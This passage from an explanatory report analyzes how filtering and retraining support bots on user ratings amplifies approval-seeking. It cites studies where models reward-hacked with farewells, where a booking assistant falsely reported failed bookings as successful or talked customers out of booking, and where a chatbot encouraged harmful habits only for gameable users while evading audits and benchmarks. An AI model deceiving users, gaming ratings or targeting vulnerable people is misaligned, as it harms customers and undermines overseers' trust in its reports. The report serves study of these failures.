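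Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, calculate the best threshold for a simple case. An agent can remain in any situation it chooses, and rewards run from 0 to 1. High rewards are plentiful, but the observed reward is false in up to 0.1% of situations. The agent picks at random among the situations whose observed reward exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.97, its expected reward is at worst 0.06 below the best possible. With a threshold of 0.5, the worst-case loss is about 0.50, because the agent accepts mediocre situations. With a threshold of 0.999, there is no useful guarantee, because the observed reward may be false in every situation that remains. Everitt and colleagues likewise interpret Goodhart's law to mean that a reward can stay a good measure of success if the agent does not optimize it too hard.

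### Overoptimization curves

Researchers who have both an imperfect score and a way to check the answers can observe these effects directly by increasing N and plotting the true result. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a reward model that picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers. Accuracy first rose and then fell. By N = 512, it had dropped from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on grade-school mathematics problems, from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder mathematics, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

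Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those the model usually produces, which the reward model scores inaccurately. To test this, they subtracted a penalty for unusual answers from the score. With the penalty, accuracy on the grade-school problems was 81.1% at N = 512, which supports their explanation.

Best-of-512 moves the policy by up to 5.24 nats, according to the formula for continuous scores. A noise-free filter would have to keep only about 0.5% of the log to move it as far. Most rating filters keep a much larger share and are noisier, so if a company's ratings behaved like this reward model, it would be unlikely to see such a fall after one round.

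Some scores fail under much weaker selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on Python programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, even picking the higher-scoring of two programs was worse than choosing at random. Best-of-2 moves the policy by at most 0.19 nats, about as far as a noise-free filter that keeps 82%.

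The rise and fall is common enough that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) interprets the same research more cautiously, noting that true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The shape of the curve depends on whether the score's errors favor particular replies, not just on whether the score is imperfect. If every customer rated one point too high on an open-ended scale, the scores would all be wrong, but a filter for the top 10% would select the same conversations. The results from programming suggest that a company should check each kind of problem separately, since refund disputes may go wrong at a pass rate that works well for password resets.

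### Small kept sets and tied scores

A company often has too little data to use a very strict filter. For a company with 2,000 conversations a month, like the one on Intercom's forum, keeping 1% would leave 20, and perhaps only two or three of those would be refund disputes.

With so few examples, chance has a larger effect on which conversations the model learns from. Suppose false promises would make up 25% of the kept disputes on average. The actual share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points in a set of 100 disputes, and by about 14 in a set of 10. A model that trains repeatedly on the same few conversations also overfits, which means it memorizes details that don't carry over to new ones, such as a customer's order number or an apology that happened to appear three times. A stricter filter can therefore raise the average score of the training data and still produce a worse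 bot.

Carey's experiments give a rough idea of the trade-off. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Carey had 3,835 recordings of people controlling the robot. Imitating only the top 1%, about 38 recordings, worked substantially better than imitating all of them. In two other tasks, playing pinball (380 recordings) and driving a car up a hill (901 recordings), imitating the top-scoring recordings worked somewhat worse than imitating all of them. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning got a high score by gaming it and did worse on the true goal than filtered imitation. Carey's reasons why results may fall short of the theory include the limited number of recordings and the networks' imperfect imitation.

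Tied scores also limit how strict a rating filter can be. On the fundraising platform, 70% of the rated conversations received a 5, so the strictest threshold that keeps any conversations keeps 70% of them. To keep only the top 10%, the company would have to choose about one in seven of the conversations with a 5, and it could not use the ratings to choose among them.

The company then needs a tie-breaker, which adds a new metric to the filter. It might prefer the shortest conversations, the fastest replies or the highest satisfaction score estimated by a language model. Most of the selection would depend on that choice. Of the 2.30 nats that a pass rate of 10% allows, requiring a 5 accounts for 0.35 and the tie-breaker for 1.95. If the company chose the shortest conversations, it would mainly be training its bot to finish quickly, although it might still call the kept set its best-rated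 conversations. With a "resolved" flag, every conversation that passes is tied, so any further strictness comes entirely from the tie-breaker.

The company could instead choose at random among the conversations rated five. This adds no pressure, but it leaves the bot with a seventh of the data and no better examples than before.

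## What happens when the bot is retrained on its own filtered logs

One round of training with a noisy filter moves the policy only a little, by 0.16 nats in the refund example. But once the new bot is deployed, its conversations fill the next log, so a company that retrains every month is filtering conversations from a bot that the filter has already changed.

### The policy after k rounds

Assume that the company uses the same filter each month, trains each new bot only on the latest kept set, and has enough data for perfect imitation. Assume also that customers keep reacting to each reply as they did before, so s(x, y) stays the same. Each round applies the reweighting formula to the probabilities from the round before, so s(x, y) multiplies each reply's probability again. After k rounds,

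πk(y | x) = π0(y | x) × s(x, y)^k / Zk(x)

where Zk(x) is the sum of π0(y | x) × s(x, y)^k over all replies to x. For the refund disputes, this gives:

| Round | Honest refusal | Permitted alternative | False promise | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 70% | 20% | 10% | 32% |
| 1 | 43.8% | 31.3% | 25% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 35.2% | 45.1% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 30.6% | 62.6% | 66.7% |

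A false promise passes the filter four times as often as an honest refusal, so each round of retraining quadruples the ratio of false promises to refusals. The old bot made one false promise for every seven refusals. After three rounds, the bot makes about nine for every refusal. After ten, it would make a false promise in 98% of disputes.

The permitted alternative, which was the real improvement in service, is most common after the second round. A reply becomes more common only while it passes the filter more often than the average reply, and by then the average pass rate has risen above the alternative's 50%.

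Raising a reply's chance of approval to the power of k gives its chance of pleasing k customers in a row. A reply with an 80% chance of pleasing one customer has a 0.8^3 chance, about 51%, of pleasing three. Three rounds therefore have the same effect as one round in which the company shows each of the old bot's replies to three customers and keeps it only if all three approve. Only 8.2% of the old bot's replies to disputes would pass that test, although the company sees much higher pass rates of 32%, 44% and 58% in the three separate rounds. The bot ends up 1.12 nats from where it started, about seven times as far as after one round.

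In a conversation with several turns, the formula needs a correction, because the pass probability of an early turn depends on how well the bot handles the rest. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) covers this case. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by the expected reward after it under the current policy, divided by the policy's average. As the policy improves, the expected reward after any given action rises or stays the same, so s changes from round to round. The loop still converges to the policy with the highest reward, but the proof assumes that the model can represent any policy, which no real model can.

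### Why the dashboard keeps improving

The pass rate after one round is the sum of π1(y | x) × s(x, y). Substituting the reweighting formula for π1 gives

new pass rate = p + Var(s) / p

where Var(s) is the variance of the pass probability across the current bot's replies. In the refund example the variance is 0.0396, and 0.0396 / 0.32 is the 12-point gain of the first round. The next two rounds add 13 and 9 points. A variance cannot be negative, so under these assumptions the pass rate never falls. It stops rising only when every reply that the bot still gives is equally likely to pass.

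A company that watches its satisfaction score would see three good months in a row, so a rule to withdraw a new bot whenever the score drops would never apply. Meanwhile, if each false promise costs $50, the average cost per dispute would rise from $5 to $31. The company could see that increase only if it tracked complaints and goodwill payments separately from the ratings.

The kept set would also look healthier. With an even mix of disputes and password resets, disputes made up 26% of the first kept set. If resets keep passing the filter 90% of the time, disputes make up 33% of the second and 39% of the third, because the bot is getting better at pleasing customers with disputes. An employee worried about the shortage of dispute examples would conclude that it was easing without intervention.

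### Fixed and relative pass marks

How long the pressure lasts depends on the filter. Suppose a program checks, without error, whether each reply about a parcel contains a tracking number. Every reply then has a pass probability of 0 or 1. The first round removes all the replies without a number, and everything passes in the second. A fixed pass mark with noiseless scoring therefore has no further effect after one round, because 1^k = 1 and 0^k = 0 in the formula.

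Customer ratings are noisy, so most replies have a pass probability between 0 and 1. Raising these probabilities to higher powers keeps increasing the ratios between them. A company that keeps every conversation rated 4 or 5 will therefore continue to change its bot as long as some replies pass more often than others. The changes get smaller as the pass rate rises, but each one moves the bot toward the reply that passes most often.

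A relative rule, such as keeping the top 10% of each month's log, discards 90% of the replies every round, however good they have become. If scores are noiseless and there are no ties, two rounds keep what was originally the top 1%, and three rounds keep the top 0.1%. The bot that gave far too generous replies 0.5% of the time, and always got the highest scores for them, would give them 5% of the time after one round, 50% after two and every time after three. If the company had instead kept the first month's top-10% cutoff score for every round, the share would have stayed at 5%.

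A company can adopt a relative rule without meaning to. If it wants 5,000 training conversations every month from steady traffic, or raises the rating cutoff because nearly everyone now gives a 4, it is selecting a fixed fraction of its conversations. If it breaks ties between top ratings by choosing the shortest conversations, its bot will get briefer every month, because each new log has its own shortest tenth.

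### Users who pick their favorite of several outputs

Ferbach and colleagues proved similar results for a slightly different kind of selection. Their example is Midjourney, an image generator that returns four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, from which other models can learn. In the mathematical version, the user sees K outputs drawn from the model and picks output i with probability

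e^r(i) / ( e^r(1) + … + e^r(K) )

where r is a hidden reward that stands for the user's taste. With two outputs whose rewards differ by one point, the user picks the better one 73% of the time. The next model trains only on the picks. It never sees the rewards or the rejected outputs.

The main lemma concerns the average of e^r, which rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. The more the outputs differ in appeal, the faster the average rises. Convergence follows by contradiction. The share of outputs close to the maximum never shrinks from one round to the next. As long as the average stays clearly below the maximum, the outputs must therefore still differ in reward, so the variance stays above some fixed amount, and each round adds at least a fixed amount to the average. That can happen only a limited number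 of times before the average passes any level below the maximum. The variance then goes to zero.

With repeated retraining, the model approaches a state where it produces only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as the first model did. If customers liked five wordings of the false promise equally and better than anything else, the bot would keep all five and lose every other reply. Ferbach and colleagues describe this as a collapse in diversity.

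They also connect the loop to reinforcement learning. When the user chooses among very many outputs, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and rescales, where r is the output's reward. After t rounds, the probability has been multiplied by e^(t × r), again up to rescaling. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π0), where π0 is the original model, and its best policy multiplies each of the original probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales. So t rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. One round corresponds to β = 1, and ten rounds to β = 0.1.

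The result also applies to a support log if log s(x, y) replaces the reward, because e^(k × log s) equals s^k. An engineer chooses the coefficient in reinforcement learning, but each retraining in the filtering loop lowers it automatically.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 pictures, simulated users picked 2,500 of them, and the model retrained on the picks. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model eventually produced almost only airplanes.

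In the next experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, regardless of class. The reward included no term for airplanes or cats, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose in every round, and the ten classes, which were about equally common at the start, became increasingly unequal in frequency. A support metric can have similar side effects. If customers with simple questions about delivery tend to rate short replies highly, the bot may become curt with everyone, even though no one was scoring length.

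Each main result is from a single run because retraining is expensive, but three repeat runs gave very similar curves. The users were simulated with a fixed, known reward, so the experiments test the mathematics of the loop and not how people behave.

### Expert iteration, STaR, ReST and RAFT

Researchers often run such loops on purpose. In expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues proposed in 2017, a search procedure repeatedly finds better moves than the model would choose by itself, and the model learns to imitate them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the search with a filter. A language model writes out its reasoning for each question, the program keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer, and the model trains on it and tries again. A six-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a model 30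 times its size.

ReST (reinforced self-training) generates a batch of outputs and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score cutoff each time. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) works in small batches, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring output from each best-of-N sample. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) shows that all of these methods fit the expectation-maximization scheme of selecting outputs and then imitating them, and that ReST's rising cutoff has no effect when scores are only 0 or 1.

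These loops gain from later rounds because a real model generalizes. After learning from the questions it solved, it solves some that it had always failed, and these solutions become new training examples. In theory, a fixed, nearly noiseless check against the correct answer should have no further effect after one round, but the theory treats each problem separately and assumes unlimited samples. Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds helped or only the extra data did. On competition mathematics, Google's PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions per problem. A support bot that generalizes could likewise move beyond the replies in its first log, toward better service or new ways to please.

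More rounds did not always help. On a set of programming problems called APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and performance on new problems then fell while performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stalled once the model stopped solving new questions, because the filter discards every failure. They got the model improving again by showing it the correct answer and asking for reasoning that led there. A support desk has no correct answers to show its bot, so if every reply to a certain problem fails the filter, the bot gets no training examples for that problem.

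A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) trains a group of cooperating models with ReST, taking training examples only from sequences of actions, such as searching before answering, that reliably lead to good rewards. A support desk could do the same by averaging the ratings of all conversations in which the bot took the same steps. This would remove much of the effect of luck, but a false promise would still pass the filter if it reliably earned a 5.

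### Starting again from the base model

Fine-tuning the original base model every month, instead of continuing from last month's bot, does not stop the drift if the training data come from last month's bot. The formula for πk does not include the starting weights, so a model that imitates the kept set perfectly reproduces its proportions wherever training began. In the third month, 63% of the kept set is false promises.

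STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues both restart from the base model in every round and still improve from one round to the next, so the accumulated selection must be in the data. When Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the previous round's model on programming, the results on APPS were similar, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a test outside the training data. Restarting therefore reduces the side effects of long training without undoing what the filter has selected. If the company trains only briefly, the new bot also keeps some of the base model's habits, so each round has a weaker effect.

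To apply only one round of selection for high ratings, the company would have to change the data as well as the starting model, by training the base model on the original bot's filtered log.

Adding older logs slows the loop. Suppose traffic is the same each month and the company trains on every conversation it has kept so far. The share of false promises then rises from 10% to 25%, 37% and 45%, compared with 25%, 45% and 63% when it trains on the latest log alone. Each new month is a smaller part of the pool, so the share rises more slowly each time. It keeps rising because every conversation in the pool has passed the filter at least once, and the newest ones come from a bot that already reflects several rounds of filtering.

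### Mixing in original data

A stronger brake is to include unfiltered conversations from the original bot in every round. Suppose they make up a fraction α of the training examples for disputes. Each round then averages the original policy with the filtered one:

π(next) = α × π0 + (1 − α) × (current policy × s / current pass rate)

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derived where this process ends:

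π*(y | x) = α × π0(y | x) / ( 1 − (1 − α) × s(x, y) / c )

where c is the pass rate of the final policy, which has to be the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With half original data, the false promises in the refund example rise from 10% to 17.5%, 23% and 27% over three rounds and level off at 34%.

| Original data in each round | False promises in the long run | Permitted alternatives | Pass rate |
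|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | 73% |
| 50% | 34% | 21% | 47% |
| 90% | 12% | 21% | 33% |

Mixing in the original data limits how much the bot changes, for better or worse. When original data makes up 50% of the mix, the bot still makes more than three times as many false promises as the old bot did, while the rate at which it offers permitted alternatives is almost back to the original 20%. At 90%, the bot barely changes, so the company gains little from collecting ratings.

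Mixing in original data also holds back tricks that the bot picks up later. Each round, mixing halves the share of any reply that never occurs in the original log, and selection multiplies what is left by the reply's pass probability divided by the average pass probability. The reply dies out if it passes less than twice as often as the average reply. Once the average pass rate reaches 47%, a trick must work on more than 94% of customers to keep growing.

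The guarantees are weaker when users choose among a small number of outputs, K. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original if more than (K − 1)/K of the data is original, which is three-quarters for four options. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles on a single policy under the same condition, but leave open what happens below that share. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In an image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, where two-thirds of the data were real pictures, the ten classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward rose and then leveled off.

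Returning to the original log is also an arbitrary choice. That log contains the old bot's mistakes as well as its honest answers, and it becomes outdated when the shop changes its products or policies.

### When customers disagree, cheat or change

The formula assumes that a given reply's probability of passing the filter is the same every month. Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes this assumption in several ways.

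Ordinary disagreement among customers makes little difference. Zhao and colleagues let users have different tastes and make random errors, and found that the loop optimizes an average over all of them. In a support log, s(x, y) is already an average of this kind.

They also found that without original data, the end point is unstable. If the two most popular replies are almost tied, a tiny change in customers' tastes decides which one survives. This is mostly a long-term concern for a support desk. If two replies start out equally common and pass the filter 80% and 79% of the time, the first needs about 55 rounds to become twice as common as the second. By comparison, Meituan's developers put their Keeta agent through five iterations.

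Dishonest ratings can do more damage. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a competitor who pays people to pick bad outputs. The loop still reaches the best outcome if the dishonest raters' preferences correlate positively with those of genuine users, but this is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked the image classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. Reversing 20% of the preference labels at random slowed the model's progress, while reversing a carefully chosen 20% drove it toward the classes that users liked least.

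Adding real pictures pulled the model back toward the original mix of classes but not toward what users wanted. Few support desks face deliberate sabotage, but some have customers with an interest in the outcome. Customers who give a 5 only when the bot bends the refund rules for them would push the bot in the same direction every month, without coordinating or meaning any harm.

The company can be a second judge of the bot's outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs for training and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. If the two share some favorites, only those survive. If they share none, the owner decides which outputs remain possible and the public chooses among them. The paper also proves that when the two sides' favorites differ, no such loop can at once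 keep both sides' favorites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point.

If a conversation must pass a policy check and also satisfy the customer, and the two are independent, its chance of passing the filter is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose the policy check catches half of the false promises and never rejects anything else. False promises then pass with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, which is below the 0.5 for the permitted alternative. They peak at 17% after three rounds, and then the permitted alternative replaces them. The policy check can change where the loop ends even if it misses half the violations, because it is applied in every round.

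However, the second judge may share the bot's faults. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language feedback, warns that a loop can amplify systematic biases when the same model writes the outputs and judges them. Some support vendors already score their bots' conversations with their own AI. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs, such as one that writes captions for pictures and one that draws pictures from captions. A larger share of user-selected data always brings a single model closer to users' preferences, but with two models it can move the result further away, because selecting data for one model changes the data for the other, which in turn affects the first. A company that retrains both its bot and the model that estimates satisfaction has such a pair.

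Customers' standards can also shift in response to the bot. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users' taste moves a little each round toward the model's current output. The loop then has many possible end points, and an output with a large enough early lead takes over. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, airplanes went from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users started out preferring airplanes, and cats took over when users started out preferring cats. With 90% real pictures in each round, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

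The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rare classes to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell short when reference data drawn evenly from all classes made up half of the data, but all four met the target when reference data chosen to favor the rare classes made up only a third. A support desk could likewise mix in extra honest refusals instead of a random sample of old conversations.

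In support, customers' tastes could change in either direction. Customers who get a voucher for every late parcel may come to expect one and give a low rating without it, which would lower the pass probability of an ordinary apology and speed up the loop. Customers who were promised a refund and never got it may distrust the next promise. If enough of them returned to push the pass probability of false promises below 50%, retraining would shift the bot toward permitted alternatives. Whether this happens in time depends on how often the same people contact the shop, because someone who buys one sofa in ten years gives the bot a 5 for the promise and never rates it again.

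### How this differs from model collapse

Many researchers have warned about model collapse, which can happen when models train on their own output. In the simplest case, each model trains on an unfiltered random sample of the previous model's output, and the sample leaves out some rare things. Suppose a bot correctly answers a question about an unusual device in one of every 1,000 conversations. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 74% chance of omitting that answer, in which case the next bot may lose it. Over many rounds, these losses add up, along with errors from imperfect training.

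With unlimited data and perfect imitation, retraining a bot on its own unfiltered logs would change nothing, since each model would be an exact copy of the last. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this holds even when the model is trained on a fixed mixture of outputs from all earlier versions. Filtering the logs changes the bot even under these ideal conditions. More data helps a company avoid losing rare answers by accident, but it also makes the bot follow the filter more precisely.

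The symptoms also differ from those of model collapse, which makes outputs noticeably worse, with problems such as repetition or distorted pictures. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, image quality did not drop much over the rounds, even when the attack had turned the model toward the pictures users liked least. After several rounds of filtering, a support bot may write as fluently as before and get better ratings. Tests for garbled or repetitive text would therefore miss a bot that promises a refund to most people who ask.

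Both processes can run at once, especially when the filter keeps few conversations. But support logs have one protection that many self-training loops lack, because real customers bring a new mix of problems each month, in their own words, and only the replies come from the bot.

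## What models learned when trained on user approval

The formulas for filtering and retraining show that a bot will do more of whatever earns approval, but not what real users approve of or how readily a real model learns it. Since 2023, researchers and companies have trained several models on signs of users' approval, though none in quite the same conditions as a support desk that filters its logs by rating.

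### Love Reactions on Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts and compared them on live traffic. They chose the heart partly because it predicted whether new users came back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

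Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, so keeping only those would have discarded nearly all the data. The team instead trained a reward model on a million examples from real conversations to predict the chance of a heart. This model had two weaknesses that would also matter in customer support. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them, and it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from nonfactual ones.

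The training was close to repeated filtered behavior cloning. Over thousands of steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts, and a KL penalty limited how much the model could change. The team gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each of the three versions then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

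| Weight on hearts | Replies with a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% (up 9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% (up 28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained for hearts. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Both versions also ended replies with a question, such as how else they could help, about half as often as before. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

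The goodbyes were the clearest case of reward hacking. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the higher weight answered each message with a farewell. Other replies ended with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" People tend to add a heart when they finish a conversation they enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one, even though the farewell wasn't what made the conversation good.

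If that ratio held for every kind of prompt, the reweighting formula implies that one round of filtering directly on hearts would double the share of messages containing "bye", to about 1.4%. The version with the higher weight nearly quadrupled the original share. Per 100,000 replies, that version earned 28 more hearts and produced about 2,100 more messages containing "bye".

Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at the higher weight, but more than half of the increase in the word count had already happened at the lower weight. A reviewer looking for absurd transcripts would have missed that earlier increase.

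A support bot could easily learn the same habit. Its customers also give their ratings at the end, and many "resolved" flags reward a bot for closing the conversation. Plain filtering has no helpfulness reward, safety reward or KL penalty to restrain the model. But filtering on one month's noisy ratings applies much less selection pressure than thousands of training steps against a reward model.

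The reward model predicted user approval very well, but training on it still made the chatbot less helpful. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts on live traffic.

### Which signal the company picks

Models trained on other signs of approval learn different habits. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these signs using public logs from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot built for social conversation. The logs contained 3.1 million bot messages from August 2022 to January 2023. The researchers ignored explicit ratings and looked at what the user wrote next.

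For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a bot message would get the desired reply, such as one of at least 20 words or one that expressed joy. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the researchers used the one the classifier scored highest. This method, called best-of-20, shifts the policy by up to 2.05 nats of KL divergence without retraining the bot. Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model labeled the faults in the messages. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

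| Signal from the user's next message | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive tone, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

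Selecting messages that got any reply made the bot more controversial and less friendly, and crowdworkers liked it no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to make them answer. Selecting for joy halved the controversial messages and made the bot more popular. Selecting messages that got long replies produced the largest lead among crowdworkers but also more unfriendly messages.

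The results for joy are encouraging for rating filters, since a satisfaction score is closer to joy than to reply length. A "resolved" flag that counts silence as success would not reward provocation, because it favors the absence of a reply over "any reply at all".

Pang and colleagues suggest that redeploying the bot and collecting new logs could correct side effects such as too many questions, but they did not do this. It would work only if the signal fell when the bot asked too much. If users kept answering, selecting for replies would favor even more questions in the next round.

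### A booking assistant that hid its errors

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the retraining loop with language models acting as users. One of their four settings, in which an assistant helps people book flights, hotels, restaurants and events, is close to customer support. In one scenario, a customer wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary and gives the date and theater. The assistant calls the booking tool, which returns a database error that the customer cannot see, so only the assistant knows that the booking failed.

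The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Another copy of the model played the customer and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the program labeled the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. It then trained the assistant on them with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which makes the good examples more likely and the bad ones less likely.

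Simulated customers tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted that a booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned three ways to avoid admitting it. It told customers that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on their plans (for example, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book.

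The first of these is the false promise from the refund example, but nobody wrote it into the experiment. Before training, the assistant behaved well almost all the time, and the harmful replies had to come from random variation in its own output. Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also behaved much worse after training on user feedback.

A support desk that filters its logs discards the failures, so it is not using KTO. Before using KTO, Williams and colleagues tried a version of expert iteration in which the assistant imitated only the top-rated sixteenth of conversations in each round, which is a form of filtered behavior cloning. It led to similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the support desk's method, but the finding is preliminary and the researchers describe it only briefly.

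The setup also differs from a real support desk in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The tool always failed, whereas a real one usually works. If it failed in 2% of conversations, the formula would still give lying a higher score in those conversations, but the training data would contain far fewer examples of lying, and the model might carry over honest habits from the rest. Real customers also eventually find out that they have no tickets, though often only after rating the conversation. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to measure how common it would be.

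### Misleading only the customers who reward it

In the booking scenarios, no customer could see the error. The researchers also tested what happens when only a few people reward bad behavior. In this setting, simulated users told a chatbot about problems such as gambling or smoking. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. The others gave high ratings for sound advice.

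When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because a note about each user described some as easily convinced and others as independent. In a version where half the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to tell them apart even though the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When nothing in the opening message separated the two groups, it relied on how the conversation developed, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

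The majority's honest ratings did not protect the minority because the reweighting formula applies separately to each x, which includes all the information the model has about the customer. If customers who mention a dispute with their bank give a 5 only when the bot bends the rules, a filter can teach the bot to bend the rules only for them.

Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of customers get bad treatment, a random audit of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of missing them all. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not help either. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and those trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

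Williams and colleagues also had a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, although it often accepted deceiving people for their own benefit. It rarely gave explicitly harmful motives. This fits the view that training can select for high ratings without producing a model that seeks them, but written reasoning is weak evidence because it may not reflect what determines the reply.

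### Vetoes and extra safety data

Williams and colleagues tried to remove bad conversations before training by having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge each one and veto any it found harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful, even though the researchers had told it that customers could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

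In the refund example, a policy check that caught half of the false promises was enough to reverse their growth, but that example had only one kind of bad reply. The booking assistant had several, and when the veto removed one, the kind that was next best at keeping the customer happy took its place.

In the conversations about personal problems and in another setting about politics, the veto worked better as a filter, and most of what it let through was only mildly problematic. The models still learned to produce much worse replies than those they had trained on, because they generalized from the borderline examples instead of only imitating them.

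The team tried three other forms of veto: a longer set of written principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and using vetoed conversations as negative examples. The vetoes often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting, and using the scale and negative examples together did not combine their advantages.

The second remedy was to mix general safety examples into each round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior. But they improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so the models looked safer than they were.

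A likely reason this result differs from the calculation, in which mixing in original data holds the loop back, is that the safety examples covered other situations. The calculation adds honest replies to the same problem, such as refund disputes, while the safety examples came from two general collections, one made by Anthropic and one called PKU SafeRLHF. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests in one kind of conversation and keep encouraging gamblers in another.

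### From flattery to other tricks

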